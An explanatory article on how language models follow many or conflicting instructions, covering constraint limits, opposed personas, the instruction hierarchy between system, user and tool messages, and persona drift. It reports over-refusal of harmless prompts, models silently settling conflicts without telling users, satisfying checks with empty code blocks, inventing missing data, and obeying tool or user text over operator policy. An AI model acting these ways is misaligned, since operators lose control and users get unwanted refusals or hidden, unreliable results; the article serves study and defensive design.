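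Newer models have done better than these results. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring software, repeated the test with a larger vocabulary and described the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750. Some models also failed in new ways. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many prompts, apparently because combinations of harmless words triggered a safety filter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output limit on reasoning. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway through very long lists and wrote that the request was impractical.

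Arize concludes that operators can now put thousands of instructions in a prompt, but acknowledges that the test covers only whether models include given words. This limitation matters because including a word is a single decision, while many other constraints need attention throughout the reply. GPT-5.5 was also the best model in Vasileva's test, but it met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Across Vasileva's 15 models, the success rate for required words was 98% when they were the only constraint and 80% over the whole test. For acrostics, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, it fell from 99% to 50%.

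There is therefore no general answer to how many instructions a model can follow. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, proposes a standard unit, a rule that replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 at the highest density of words to replace. The unit makes it possible to compare models, but nobody has yet shown how many units a rule such as "be tactful" is worth.

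Real prompts are long enough for the problem to matter. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from agent applications. These instructions averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. Kutomanov reports that even the best model completely followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, which is roughly what the formula gives if a model follows each constraint 90% of the time. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, the format of the prompt, and whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message. According to Kutomanov's summary, by 80 rules nearly every reply from each of the five models broke at least one rule, regardless of the format or where the rules were placed.

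Operators who use another language model to check compliance may not notice how often their prompts fail. Kutomanov cites work by Harada and colleagues in which 66% of replies obeyed all ten instructions according to a judge model, but 21% did according to a program.

### When one step depends on another

In a list of constraints, a mistake usually costs one instruction. In an ordered procedure, the later steps use the results of the earlier ones, so a mistake in step 3 can spoil everything after it. The chance of a flawless result is still *pⁿ*, if *p* is the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier ones were right. But the average damage is greater. If no step after the first mistake can be right, the expected number of correct steps is:

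*p* + *p*² + … + *pⁿ* = *p*(1 − *pⁿ*) / (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.95 and twenty steps, this comes to about 12, compared with 19 for twenty separate constraints. The figure of 12 is the worst case, because a model sometimes notices a mistake and corrects it.

The model also has to keep track of intermediate results. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) tested models on finite-state machines, in which each action starts from the state the previous one produced. Performance collapsed when a message contained two actions instead of one. Reasoning in writing recovered much of the loss, because the models could record the state after the first action before starting the second. Without such notes, a model has to work out the intermediate state and use it within the limited computation available for each token.

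Written plans don't help in the same way with a list of constraints, which has no intermediate result to record. When Vasileva had three models plan before writing, they could handle no more constraints than they could without a plan.

The order in which steps are written matters too. *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, a thesis from Emory University, tested six open models on rephrased quiz questions, which they had to answer either in sequence or by jumping from one to another. Jumping lowered accuracy by up to 72%, and between 33% and 60% of the failures came from taking the questions in the wrong order rather than not knowing the answer. An operator should therefore write steps in the order the model has to carry them out and avoid directions such as "then return to step 2".

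### Steps that nobody could carry out

Evidence on procedures with an impossible or meaningless step is mostly indirect. A model that reaches such a step can stop, skip it or make something up. Stopping at least makes the problem visible, whereas a model that invents a result can follow the remaining steps correctly and still reach a wrong answer. Suppose step 2 of a prompt is to look up the customer's loyalty score, and no such score exists. If the model invents a score of 7, its reasoning in step 6 may be sound and still give a discount to a customer who isn't entitled to one.

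The BullshitBench results suggest this is a real risk, since many models accept meaningless premises. Models may also satisfy the wording of a step without doing anything useful. Vasileva found that 82% of the replies that met a requirement to include code blocks did so with empty ones, which a program checking only for the blocks would have accepted.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a difficult step as impossible, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro seem to have done when they refused achievable prompts. An instruction to stop at any impossible step could make this mistake more common, so an operator should test it on both working and broken procedures.

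### Contradictions that look like overload

Two conflicting instructions sometimes cause failures that seem to come from having too many instructions. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined up to 20 instructions at random from a pool of 22. Three models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time, but when given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

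But the pool contains 15 pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. Choosing 20 of the 22 instructions at random includes about 12 of these pairs on average, so no model could have scored 100%. In one case with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini obeyed a request for JSON, a rigid data format, and broke four others by doing so. One required a heading, which JSON doesn't allow, and another required lowercase text throughout. Nothing in the reply indicated that the model had dropped half of its instructions.

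Anand and Chattaraj also report that about 12% of the pairs that a model could satisfy failed more often than the separate success rates predict. (Their 95% confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, doesn't contain this estimate.) For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never combined exactly five bullet points with a section on assumptions. Vasileva found hardly any such interference, perhaps because the test excluded combinations that its compatibility checker rejected, which made up 98% of combinations at 12 constraints.

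Vasileva designed 444 prompts to be impossible to satisfy, and the models consistently gave up the same constraint in each type of conflict. When told to avoid the letter "e" and to include a word such as "telephone", they included the word in 73% of replies and never avoided the letter. When told to avoid digits and to give numbers with a certain sum, they avoided digits 91% of the time and never gave the numbers. The models may have kept the easier constraint in each pair, so these results don't show a general preference for inclusion or for prohibition.

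Tests of how a model handles two conflicting instructions don't necessarily predict how it handles three. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, describe a model's priorities as a graph in which an arrow runs from the winning instruction to the losing one. The arrows can change with the context and form a circle. For example, a model might put brevity before citations, citations before a friendly tone, and a friendly tone before brevity. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how common such circles are.

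### Opposed personas in one prompt

Contradictions between roles are harder to detect with a program, because no single sentence in the reply has to violate a rule. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, put two opposed personas in the same system prompt and gave neither priority. The instruction hierarchy is no help here, since both come from the same message. (Lee and colleagues contrast this with work by Koo and colleagues, also from 2026, on clashes between a model's predefined persona and the user's input.) The eight pairs were:

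- helpful and cautious assistants
- a quantitative analyst and a plain-speaking explainer
- a buyer and a seller
- a supportive ally and a critic
- a risk-taker and a risk-avoider
- a conservative and a progressive
- a deontologist, who judges acts by moral rules, and a utilitarian, who judges them by their consequences
- an introvert and an extravert

Five small to mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each answered 20 ordinary questions for every pair of personas, three times under each version of the prompt. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the replies. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of replies when asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, but in only 22% when answering an ordinary question. Another 36% of the replies to ordinary questions mentioned some tension without calling the personas incompatible, and 42% mentioned none.

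Lee and colleagues infer that models often recognize a conflict and settle it without telling the user. The 72% rules out a general inability to see the conflict, but the wording of the prompts probably discouraged models from disclosing it. Two of the three versions told the model to respond in the first person "as this person" or "as this single person", and the third asked for an answer from a single, combined identity. A model that discussed its contradictory instructions would have broken character. Some of the pairs are also less contradictory than others, since many people are sociable at work and keep to themselves at home. A version without the request to stay in character would show how much that request reduces disclosure.

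The models took one side in 45% of their replies, compromised in 30%, and presented the two views separately in 23%. Neither side of the pairs had much of an advantage on average, but the results varied widely between pairs. In the buyer-seller pair, 48% of replies took the buyer's side and 14% the seller's.

Even a reply that looks like a compromise can favor one persona. Lee and colleagues had the judge score each reply from −2 (entirely the first persona) to +2 (entirely the second), and 35% of the apparent compromises scored above or below zero. With a different judge, GLM-5.2, the share was 54%, so the exact figure is unreliable. For the analyst and the explainer, the researchers also counted digits and statistics, which doesn't depend on a judge, and found that many combined replies had far fewer of them than replies from the analyst alone. An operator who asked for both precision and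 plain language would often have got mostly plain language.

### How the framing changes the answer

Lee and colleagues presented the same conflicts in three ways. The first said that the model was both one persona and the other. The second said that it held two personas and described each under its own label. The third combined the descriptions without naming either persona. To compare the results, the researchers calculated the total variation distance between the mixes of reply types:

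distance = ½ × sum of |share of a type under framing 1 − its share under framing 2|

If one framing led to 50% one-sided replies, 30% compromises and 20% separate answers, and another led to 30%, 30% and 40%, the distance between them would be ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. This means that a fifth of the replies to one framing would have to change type for the two mixes to match. The average distance was 0.283 between the three real framings, but only 0.032 between four paraphrases of the first one. Labeling the personas separately led to more separate answers, while leaving out the labels led to more one-sided ones.

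The ninefold difference is between paraphrases that changed only a few connecting words, such as "as well as" for "both", and framings that changed the structure of the prompt and, in one case, removed the names of the personas. The comparison therefore shows that structure matters more than connecting words, but not that models are insensitive to paraphrase in general. The framings also had much less effect on which persona the replies favored, so an operator who rewrites a contradictory prompt until the answers look balanced may still get answers that favor one persona.

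The order of the personas hardly mattered on average. Replies that took a side favored the first persona 52.5% of the time. For the buyer and the seller, though, replies moved toward whichever persona came first, with an average position of −0.99 when the buyer was first and −0.17 when the seller was first. In the moral pair, replies moved away from the first persona.

### Detecting a conflict and mentioning it

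Models can also detect contradictions between ordinary task instructions without telling the user about them. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added conflicting requirements to 100 requests for e-mails, stories, plans and similar texts. One request asked for an e-mail with exactly five sentences and at least ten.

When the researchers asked models directly whether a request contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 87.3%. The F1 score combines the share of real conflicts the model found with the share of its reported conflicts that were real. A model that answered yes every time would score about 66% on this test, so Gemini 1.5 Flash's score of 67.1% doesn't show that it can detect conflicts.

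The models mentioned conflicts far less often when asked to carry out the request. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning a problem in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but mentioned the conflict in only 45% of cases, usually by asking what the user wanted. The Claude models were more likely to mention conflicts when a prompt contained more of them. The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 32% with one or two conflicts to 64% with five or six. A prompt with a single contradiction is therefore the most likely to go wrong without a warning. *ConInstruct* includes no model from 2026, and newer ones may mention conflicts more often.

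He and colleagues also told the models to look for conflicts and ask for clarification. GPT-4o then questioned 96% of the requests with a conflict, up from 1%, but it also questioned 40% of those without one. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best of the four models tested on requests without a conflict, but it still questioned 22% of them, which few users would tolerate.

When the models didn't mention a conflict, they were more likely to follow whichever of the two requirements came later. This seems to contradict IFScale, where words near the start of the list did better, but a second, incompatible length limit looks like a correction of the first, and a later word on a list doesn't. The personas in *Silent Arbitration* show no consistent order effect, so an operator can't rely on putting the most important instruction last.

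### A six-step prompt with two incompatible steps

Suppose an operator gives a tax assistant these instructions:

1. Identify the tax year.
2. Find the deductions that apply.
3. Show the user every line of the calculation.
4. Check the total.
5. Round it to the nearest dollar.
6. Reply with the total and nothing else.

Each step is reasonable, but no reply can satisfy both step 3 and step 6. Perhaps the operator wrote step 3 for users who wanted to see the working and added step 6 months later, when another program began to read the replies. The table lists ways a model could resolve the conflict.

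| Resolution | What the user receives | What the operator can't tell from the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore step 3 | "$4,210" | Which deductions the model used and whether it checked the total |
| Ignore step 6 | The full calculation | That the other program can't read the reply |
| Compromise | The total and a one-sentence explanation | That the model has followed neither step completely |
| Separate the two | The calculation, then the total on its own line | That step 6 has failed, since the last line looks right |
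| Reinterpret step 3 | The total, with the calculation in hidden reasoning | That the model took "show the user" to mean "work out" |
| Ask for clarification | A question about which format to use | Nothing, if the operator ever reads the conversation |

Asking is the most honest way to resolve a contradiction, but in a deployed product the question goes to the user, who can't edit the system prompt and may not know it exists. If the reply goes straight to another program, nobody reads the question.

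The model may also resolve the contradiction differently from one run to the next. If it ignores step 3 in 80% of replies and step 6 in the rest, an operator who tries the prompt three times has a 52% chance of seeing it ignore the same step every time. The operator might then conclude that the prompt works, and later blame the exceptions on the model's randomness.

### Removing contradictions

The surest fix is for the operator to make the decision the prompt leaves to the model. In the tax example, one instruction could replace both steps: "Give only the total, unless the user asks for the calculation." If the other program needs the total and the user needs the calculation, the operator could ask for two labeled fields instead.

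Because models can detect contradictions without disclosing them, an operator can check a prompt before deploying it by giving it to a strong model in a separate request and asking which instructions conflict. A false alarm then takes a minute of the operator's time instead of interrupting every user. The detection tests by He and colleagues used short requests with conflicts that annotators had made obvious, so a model may miss subtler ones in a prompt of several pages.

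A model can also rewrite the prompt. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group related instructions, merge duplicates and note which instruction takes priority wherever two conflict. For prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, this raised the share of instructions followed by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reordering the instructions or padding the prompt with extra words did little for the two weaker models, so their gains seem to come from the rewriting. But with 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini still followed only 32% of them. Even with a note on priorities, a model can't follow two incompatible instructions, and the model that rewrites the prompt chooses which one takes priority, so the operator should read the result before using it.

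When a prompt's only problem is its length, *AGENTIF* suggests splitting the task into smaller ones with shorter instructions. This also lets a program check each result before the next step uses it. Retrying the whole task helps less. Vasileva let three models try each prompt five times and counted a prompt as solved if any attempt succeeded completely. The gain was only about two-fifths of what independent attempts would have produced, because the models tended to fail on the same prompts again.

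## What happens when the system prompt conflicts with later messages

An operator can remove contradictions from a system prompt, but can't control whether later user messages or tool results conflict with it. Developers train models to resolve these conflicts with the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. In tests, many models follow the later message anyway, and an instruction's position in the conversation can matter more than who wrote it.

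### What OpenAI proposed

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued that language models often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from strangers. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. To fix this, they trained models to give the system message the highest priority and tool outputs the lowest.

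The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If the system message makes the model a car salesman and the user asks for Spanish, the model should switch, since it can still sell cars in Spanish. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, it should ignore the request or refuse. Wallace and colleagues treat merely off-topic requests the same way, such as asking the car salesman to explain an equation from fluid dynamics. Many operators wouldn't mind the model answering that, so a model trained on this rule may be stricter than they want.

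The researchers used two kinds of training examples to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the ranking. In the first, instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. A model trained only on conflicts might learn to ignore users altogether, so the second kind used compatible instructions. The researchers took requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split them into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to respond as if it had received the whole request at once.

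The trained model resisted conflicting instructions better in all the main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of conflict left out of its training. Describing the hierarchy in the system message without training the model on it worked much less well. The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones.

### Why a trained preference is not a permission

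The markers around a system message only affect how probable each of a language model's replies is, so the model has no equivalent of an operating system's privilege check, which blocks a command if the program lacks permission, however the command is phrased. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable, and they recommended safeguards outside the model as well, such as asking the user to approve certain actions.

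Suppose the tax assistant's system prompt forbids filing a return without the customer's approval. A well-trained model is then unlikely to file an unapproved return. If the filing software rejects any return that lacks a recorded approval, the model can't file one, whatever it writes. An operator can rely on the prompt for tone and format, where an occasional lapse is tolerable, but should enforce a rule like this one in code.

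### Simple conflicts between system and user

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models obey the system message when the user's request contradicts it. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints. For example, the system message requires at least ten sentences, but the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. They tested each pair both ways round, which gave 1,200 prompts, and used a program to check the replies. The table shows percentages for the short version of the prompts. The fourth column shows the results when the system message also includes "You must always follow this constraint".

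| Model | Follows a constraint with no conflict | Follows the system message in a conflict | Same, with the added emphasis | Mentions the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 12.0 |

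Even in the emphasized version, only GPT-4o obeyed the system message more than half the time. A length rule in a system prompt is often a default that users may change, but the emphasis rules out that reading. The two OpenAI models did best, which Geng and colleagues attribute to hierarchy training. That is plausible, although these models differ from the others in many other ways.

When the user's message contained both conflicting constraints and didn't say which took priority, all six models favored lowercase over capitals, and longer answers over shorter ones when the constraints specified a number of sentences. An operator whose system prompt asks for something the model tends to do anyway may therefore think the model is prioritizing the system prompt over the user's message when it isn't.

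### Authority, expertise and consensus

In a further experiment, Geng and colleagues dropped the system message and put both constraints in the user's message, attributed to people or sources of different standing. A CEO required one constraint and an intern the other, or the two came from the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or from 90% of experts and a minority. The researchers then calculated how often the higher-ranked source won:

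priority adherence = replies that follow only the higher-ranked constraint / replies that follow exactly one of the two

If 20 replies in 100 follow the higher-ranked constraint, 60 follow the other and 20 follow neither, priority adherence is 20/80, or 25%.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
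| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that models respond more strongly to social hierarchies, which appear throughout their pretraining data, than to the system role, which post-training added. The figures for GPT-4o mini support this well. For the other two models, the comparison with the first column is misleading. The researchers gave each constraint both labels, in both orders, so a model that ignored the labels would score about 50%. Qwen's 54% for the CEO is barely above that. Claude's scores for the CEO and for *Nature* are below 50%, which would mean it followed the intern and the blog more often. Only consensus clearly influenced all three models in the expected direction.

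The system message, by contrast, always came before the user's, so its low scores may partly reflect its position. No test set a CEO's demand in a user message against a system prompt. Social cues can have a stronger effect than the system role, but it remains unclear which a model would follow if the two conflicted directly.

### WhoWins

Unlike a user's message, a system prompt usually comes first, has the system role's markers around it, and reads like a policy. When a model ignores the system prompt, any of these differences could be responsible. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separates the effects of these differences with a benchmark called WhoWins, which keeps the wording of each instruction the same and changes only how it reaches the model.

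WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios, which AI agents wrote and the researchers reviewed. In each one, a model has to call a tool, write a file, format some output, carry out three steps in order, or decide whether to refuse an action. Up to five sources give instructions that can't all be followed in one reply, and a program determines which one the model followed. Laddha and colleagues ran 14 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 122 billion parameters. They tested the 12 Qwen models with reasoning on and off. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models always reason, so there were 26 configurations in total, which produced almost 1.9 million replies.

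In one five-way trial, the task was to produce the data a web service returns about accounts. Each source specified a different style for the field names. The table shows each style using an invented field name.

| Order | Source | Where it appeared | Requested style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator's policy | System message | accountName |
| 2 | Repository configuration | Same system message | AccountName |
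| 3 | User | User message | account-name |
| 4 | Configuration tool | Tool output | ACCOUNT_NAME |
| 5 | Saved note from an earlier session | User message, after the task | account_name |

Under the instruction hierarchy, the model should use one of the two styles in the system message. Qwen3 8B, without reasoning, called the configuration tool again and then used the tool's style, ACCOUNT_NAME. The second call returned the same instruction, so the lowest-ranked source also became the most recent. We can't tell from a single reply whether this caused the model's choice, but the totals show that position often determines which instruction a model follows.

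### What position does

Most results in WhoWins are shares of "decided" replies, those that followed an instruction from exactly one source. In one experiment, the user's instruction conflicted with the saved note. When both were in the same message as the task, models followed whichever came first in 72% to 95% of decided replies, depending on the configuration. When each had its own message, that share was 23% to 63%. Splitting a message can therefore change which instruction models follow, even if the wording stays the same.

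*ConInstruct* (He et al.) found the opposite order effect. When two requirements in a single request conflicted, models tended to follow the later one. The paper tested different models and embedded the conflicts in longer requests, so putting the important line first isn't a safe rule even within one message.

When the operator's policy came first in the system message and a conflicting instruction came in a later message, the results depended heavily on the model family. Qwen 3 models followed the policy in 6% to 17% of decided replies, and Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%. gpt-oss-20b followed it in 63% and gpt-oss-120b in 76%. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank system, developer and user messages in that order, which fits these results. But the gpt-oss family has only two models, and its chat format also differs from Qwen's, so the training may not explain the difference.

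The gpt-oss figures also leave out roughly a fifth of these models' usable replies across the experiments. The program could not score those replies, usually because the model asked for missing content instead of acting. If every unscored reply counts against the policy, the share that follows it falls to 51% in gpt-oss-120b and 35% in gpt-oss-20b. In the largest Qwen model, the same change lowers the share from about 36% to 30%.

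Most instructions in WhoWins are a single line. When the researchers embedded them in realistic text in 50 scenarios, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words, the policy's share in the gpt-oss models dropped by 15 to 30 percentage points. Real prompts can be much longer, as *AGENTIF* found, so the headline figures for gpt-oss may be too favorable for real products. The conversations were also short, so the results don't show whether the system prompt weakens as a conversation gets longer.

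### Whether the system role adds authority

Laddha and colleagues isolated the effect of the message role by also sending the operator's policy as an ordinary user message, labeled "Operator policy for this deployment". In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in the labeled user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 points across all 26 configurations.

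The drop may come from placing the policy next to the list of available tools, rather than from the system role itself. Chat templates insert that list into the first system or developer message, so moving the policy there also puts the two together. None of the configurations showed the drop in formatting tasks, which had no task tools. An operator whose agent uses tools should still test where a policy works best rather than assume it is the system message.

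In gpt-oss, the developer role does seem to carry some authority. When the policy came after the competing instruction, the model followed the policy in 88% of decided replies if it was a developer message and 54% to 63% if it was labeled user text. Moving the policy to the end also helped in Qwen 3, by 20 to 48 points, but even then the model followed it more than half the time in only three of ten configurations. Qwen 3.5's template rejects a system message that isn't first. Repeating a policy late in the conversation is only a partial remedy, because any later message gets the same advantage.

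### Conflicts among three or more sources

An operator might hope to test sources in pairs and work out the rest. That is possible if the model's choices obey Luce's choice axiom, which gives each source a fixed strength *s*:

P(operator wins) = *s*(operator) / [*s*(operator) + *s*(user) + *s*(tool)]

If the operator wins a third of conflicts with the user and half of those with the tool, the operator, user and tool have relative strengths of 1, 2 and 1, so the operator should win a quarter of three-way conflicts.

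Laddha and colleagues fitted several such models to the two-way results and used them to forecast the outcomes of conflicts among three and five sources. Accounting for whether an instruction came before or after the task improved the forecasts in every configuration, so a simple ranking of sources isn't enough. Giving each source its own strength helped in most Qwen 3.5 configurations and in both gpt-oss models, but in only three of ten Qwen 3 configurations. Chance also plays a large part, since even a forecast based on the actual results for each set and order of sources would have predicted the winner correctly in only 44% to 70% of replies.

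### Why so few replies mention the conflict

In WhoWins, at most 2.9% of decided replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged. In *Silent Arbitration*, a judge model classified 22% of replies as acknowledging a conflict between two personas. Differences between the studies could explain the gap.

Laddha and colleagues searched the answers for fixed keyword patterns and didn't read the models' reasoning. Such patterns miss acknowledgments phrased in unusual words, which a judge model could recognize. However, a judge model may also mistake a balanced answer for an acknowledgment.

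The WhoWins figure also leaves out replies in which the model asked which instruction to follow instead of choosing one. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 replies follow one instruction, 16 of those 800 mention the conflict, and another 100 replies ask about it. The rate among replies that follow an instruction is 2% (16 of 800), but 11.6% of all replies (116 of 1,000) mention the conflict or ask about it.

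The tasks differ too. A reply that consists of a tool call or a block of data has no natural place for a comment, whereas an answer to an everyday question, written for two opposed personas, can easily mention that there are two ways to see it. But the choice of model also matters a great deal. Geng and colleagues, who used a language model to find acknowledgments, got rates from 0.1% to 20.3% across models, even for plain formatting conflicts. Laddha and colleagues plan to publish every scored reply, so others could use a judge model to check how many acknowledgments the keyword search missed.

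A model that mentions a conflict doesn't necessarily follow the instruction hierarchy. In one five-way trial, Qwen3.5 27B listed all five conflicting instructions, including the operator's policy. It then followed the user's instruction, which its output described as "the most immediate and explicit instruction given in the current turn".

### Declaring priorities in the prompt

If a model doesn't infer from message roles which instructions take priority, an operator can try stating it. Geng and colleagues tested this in the 2025 version of *Control Illusion*. General guidance about priority in the system message helped four of the six models, but obedience to the higher-priority constraint stayed between 17% and 44%. Obedience rose to between 37% and 77% when the researchers also marked the constraints explicitly. Llama 3.1 70B improved most, from 14% with no guidance to 76%. With the constraints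 marked, guidance in the user's message worked slightly better, at 52% to 81%, so the models responded more to the explicit statement than to the authority of the system role.

WhoWins tests a more general scheme. Each instruction has a priority number from 1 to 6, and the system message says that lower numbers take precedence. In one trial, a priority 2 instruction asked for snake_case and a priority 5 instruction asked for camelCase. Qwen3 8B broke the rule and used camelCase.

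Across the 26 configurations, models followed the rule in 51% to 98.5% of decided replies. The smallest Qwen models performed close to chance. Reasoning helped most of the larger ones, raising the largest, Qwen3.5 122B, from 76% to 95%. A wider gap between two instructions' priority numbers made little difference once the researchers accounted for which priority should win.

Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning did best, following the rule in 98.5% of decided replies but only 87% of all usable ones. For gpt-oss-20b, the two figures were 92% and 48%. Laddha and colleagues also ruled out, for all 26 configurations, that the model could keep even two priority levels in order in 95% of usable replies. Under this standard, a reply that follows neither instruction is a failure, which is appropriate for an operator who needs the task done. Someone who only wants to prevent the lower-priority action would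 care more about the figures for decided replies.

### Training models to follow the ranking

Later work has tried to improve on the training that Wallace and colleagues used. *IH-Challenge* (Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset for training frontier models to follow the instruction hierarchy. Laddha and colleagues list it among the efforts that use reinforcement learning.

Three levels are too few for many products, where the provider, the operator, the user and several tools may all supply instructions. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use five. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of replies and makes the better reply in each pair more probable than the worse one. Bolliger and Jäger demand a larger margin between the two replies when the conflicting instructions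 are further apart in the hierarchy. In the simplest version:

margin ∝ distance between the two levels

The margin for a conflict between the first and fifth levels is therefore four times the margin for a conflict between neighboring levels. In effect, the training treats a tool output that violates the provider's safety policy as worse than a conflict between neighboring levels.

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, tried to retrain only the part of the model that resolves conflicts. They gave two models matched prompts with and without a conflict and measured how much each attention head's weights changed. The most affected heads were concentrated in layers 19 to 23 of Qwen2.5 7B and 18 to 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then trained small additions to those layers only. With this training, a team of agents scored 5.6 points higher on a set of medical questions.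 This figure measures correct answers, not how often the agents followed the system message over a conflicting one, though Wan and colleagues present it as better compliance with the hierarchy.

Making a model more compliant in general doesn't restore the system message's priority over user messages. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) tried to make models favor the system message with activation steering, but the steering strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to prefer, system or user. Even steering in random directions increased compliance.

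### What is known about closed frontier models

Neither of the two main studies covers current closed models. The closed models in *Control Illusion* are 2024 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. WhoWins includes none, partly because a hosted service can add its own system prompt and process the input in ways outsiders can't see. The gpt-oss models are the closest public evidence about OpenAI's approach, but the company's closed models may behave differently.

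According to Neumann and colleagues, OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out a "chain of command" in which some of the provider's own rules rank above anything an operator writes. A model that disregards an operator's system prompt may therefore be obeying the provider. If the provider keeps its instructions confidential, it is hard to tell whether the model is doing this or failing to follow the chain of command.

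An operator can still measure how a closed model treats a particular policy. The operator writes a few requests that conflict with the policy, runs them with the policy in the system message and again with it in a labeled user message, and has a program check which instruction each reply followed. With 100 runs per placement, this test can detect a gap as large as the one in gpt-oss, where the developer message and labeled text differed by 25 to 34 points.

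## Why an assigned role fades in long conversations

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its assigned or default persona during a conversation. For example, a model assigned the role of a stern critic may turn into a polite assistant. In 2024, Li and colleagues (not the group that tested EmotionPrompt) found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt receives less attention as more text follows it. That may explain part of the drift, but newer experiments suggest that the content of later messages often matters more than their number.

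### Measuring drift

One way to measure drift is to ask a model the same probe questions at several points. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, adapted this method from Li and colleagues. They asked models about their persona's concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again at intervals. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers compared the lists:

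drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(first answer, answer at turn *t*)

If the cosine similarity is 0.9, drift is 0.1. The formula measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a persona that has become worried by bad news could get the same score as one that has started to talk like a chatbot. Rewording an answer also produces some drift, so a researcher needs to know how much two answers differ at the start of the conversation.

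Other researchers have a language model rate how much the replies sound like an assistant or show specific traits of the persona. If the model being tested has open weights, they can also project its activations onto a direction such as the Assistant Axis, which separates the default assistant from other characters.

These measures can disagree. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still described their persona correctly when asked, even after their spontaneous behavior had drifted. Probe questions can therefore miss drift, much as the questionnaires in *The Personality Illusion* did not show how models behaved. Asking about the persona may also renew its influence on the model. A researcher can keep the question from affecting the conversation by asking it in a copy and then discarding the copy.

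### Attention dilution

Softmax weights always sum to one, so every new message competes with the system prompt for attention. Suppose a system prompt of 200 tokens is followed by 20,000 others. If all the tokens have the same score, the system prompt gets 200/20,200 of the attention, or about 1%. If its tokens score higher than the rest by *a*, its share is:

share = 200 × exp(*a*) / (200 × exp(*a*) + 20,000)

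The system prompt gets half the attention when exp(*a*) is 100, which requires an advantage *a* of ln 100, or about 4.6. With the same advantage and 200,000 other tokens, its share would fall to 9%. Raising the advantage to 6.9 would be enough to restore its share to half, because the required advantage grows only with the logarithm of the conversation's length.

Trained attention heads score some tokens much higher than others, and different heads favor different tokens, so one head might give the system prompt almost no weight while another attends mostly to it. The prompt also influences later replies indirectly, because the model's earlier replies drew on it and later tokens can attend to those replies. If a model told to act as a lawyer has already given ten lawyerly answers, those answers provide plenty of evidence of its role, even if the original role description now gets little attention.

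### Imitation, agreement and the default assistant

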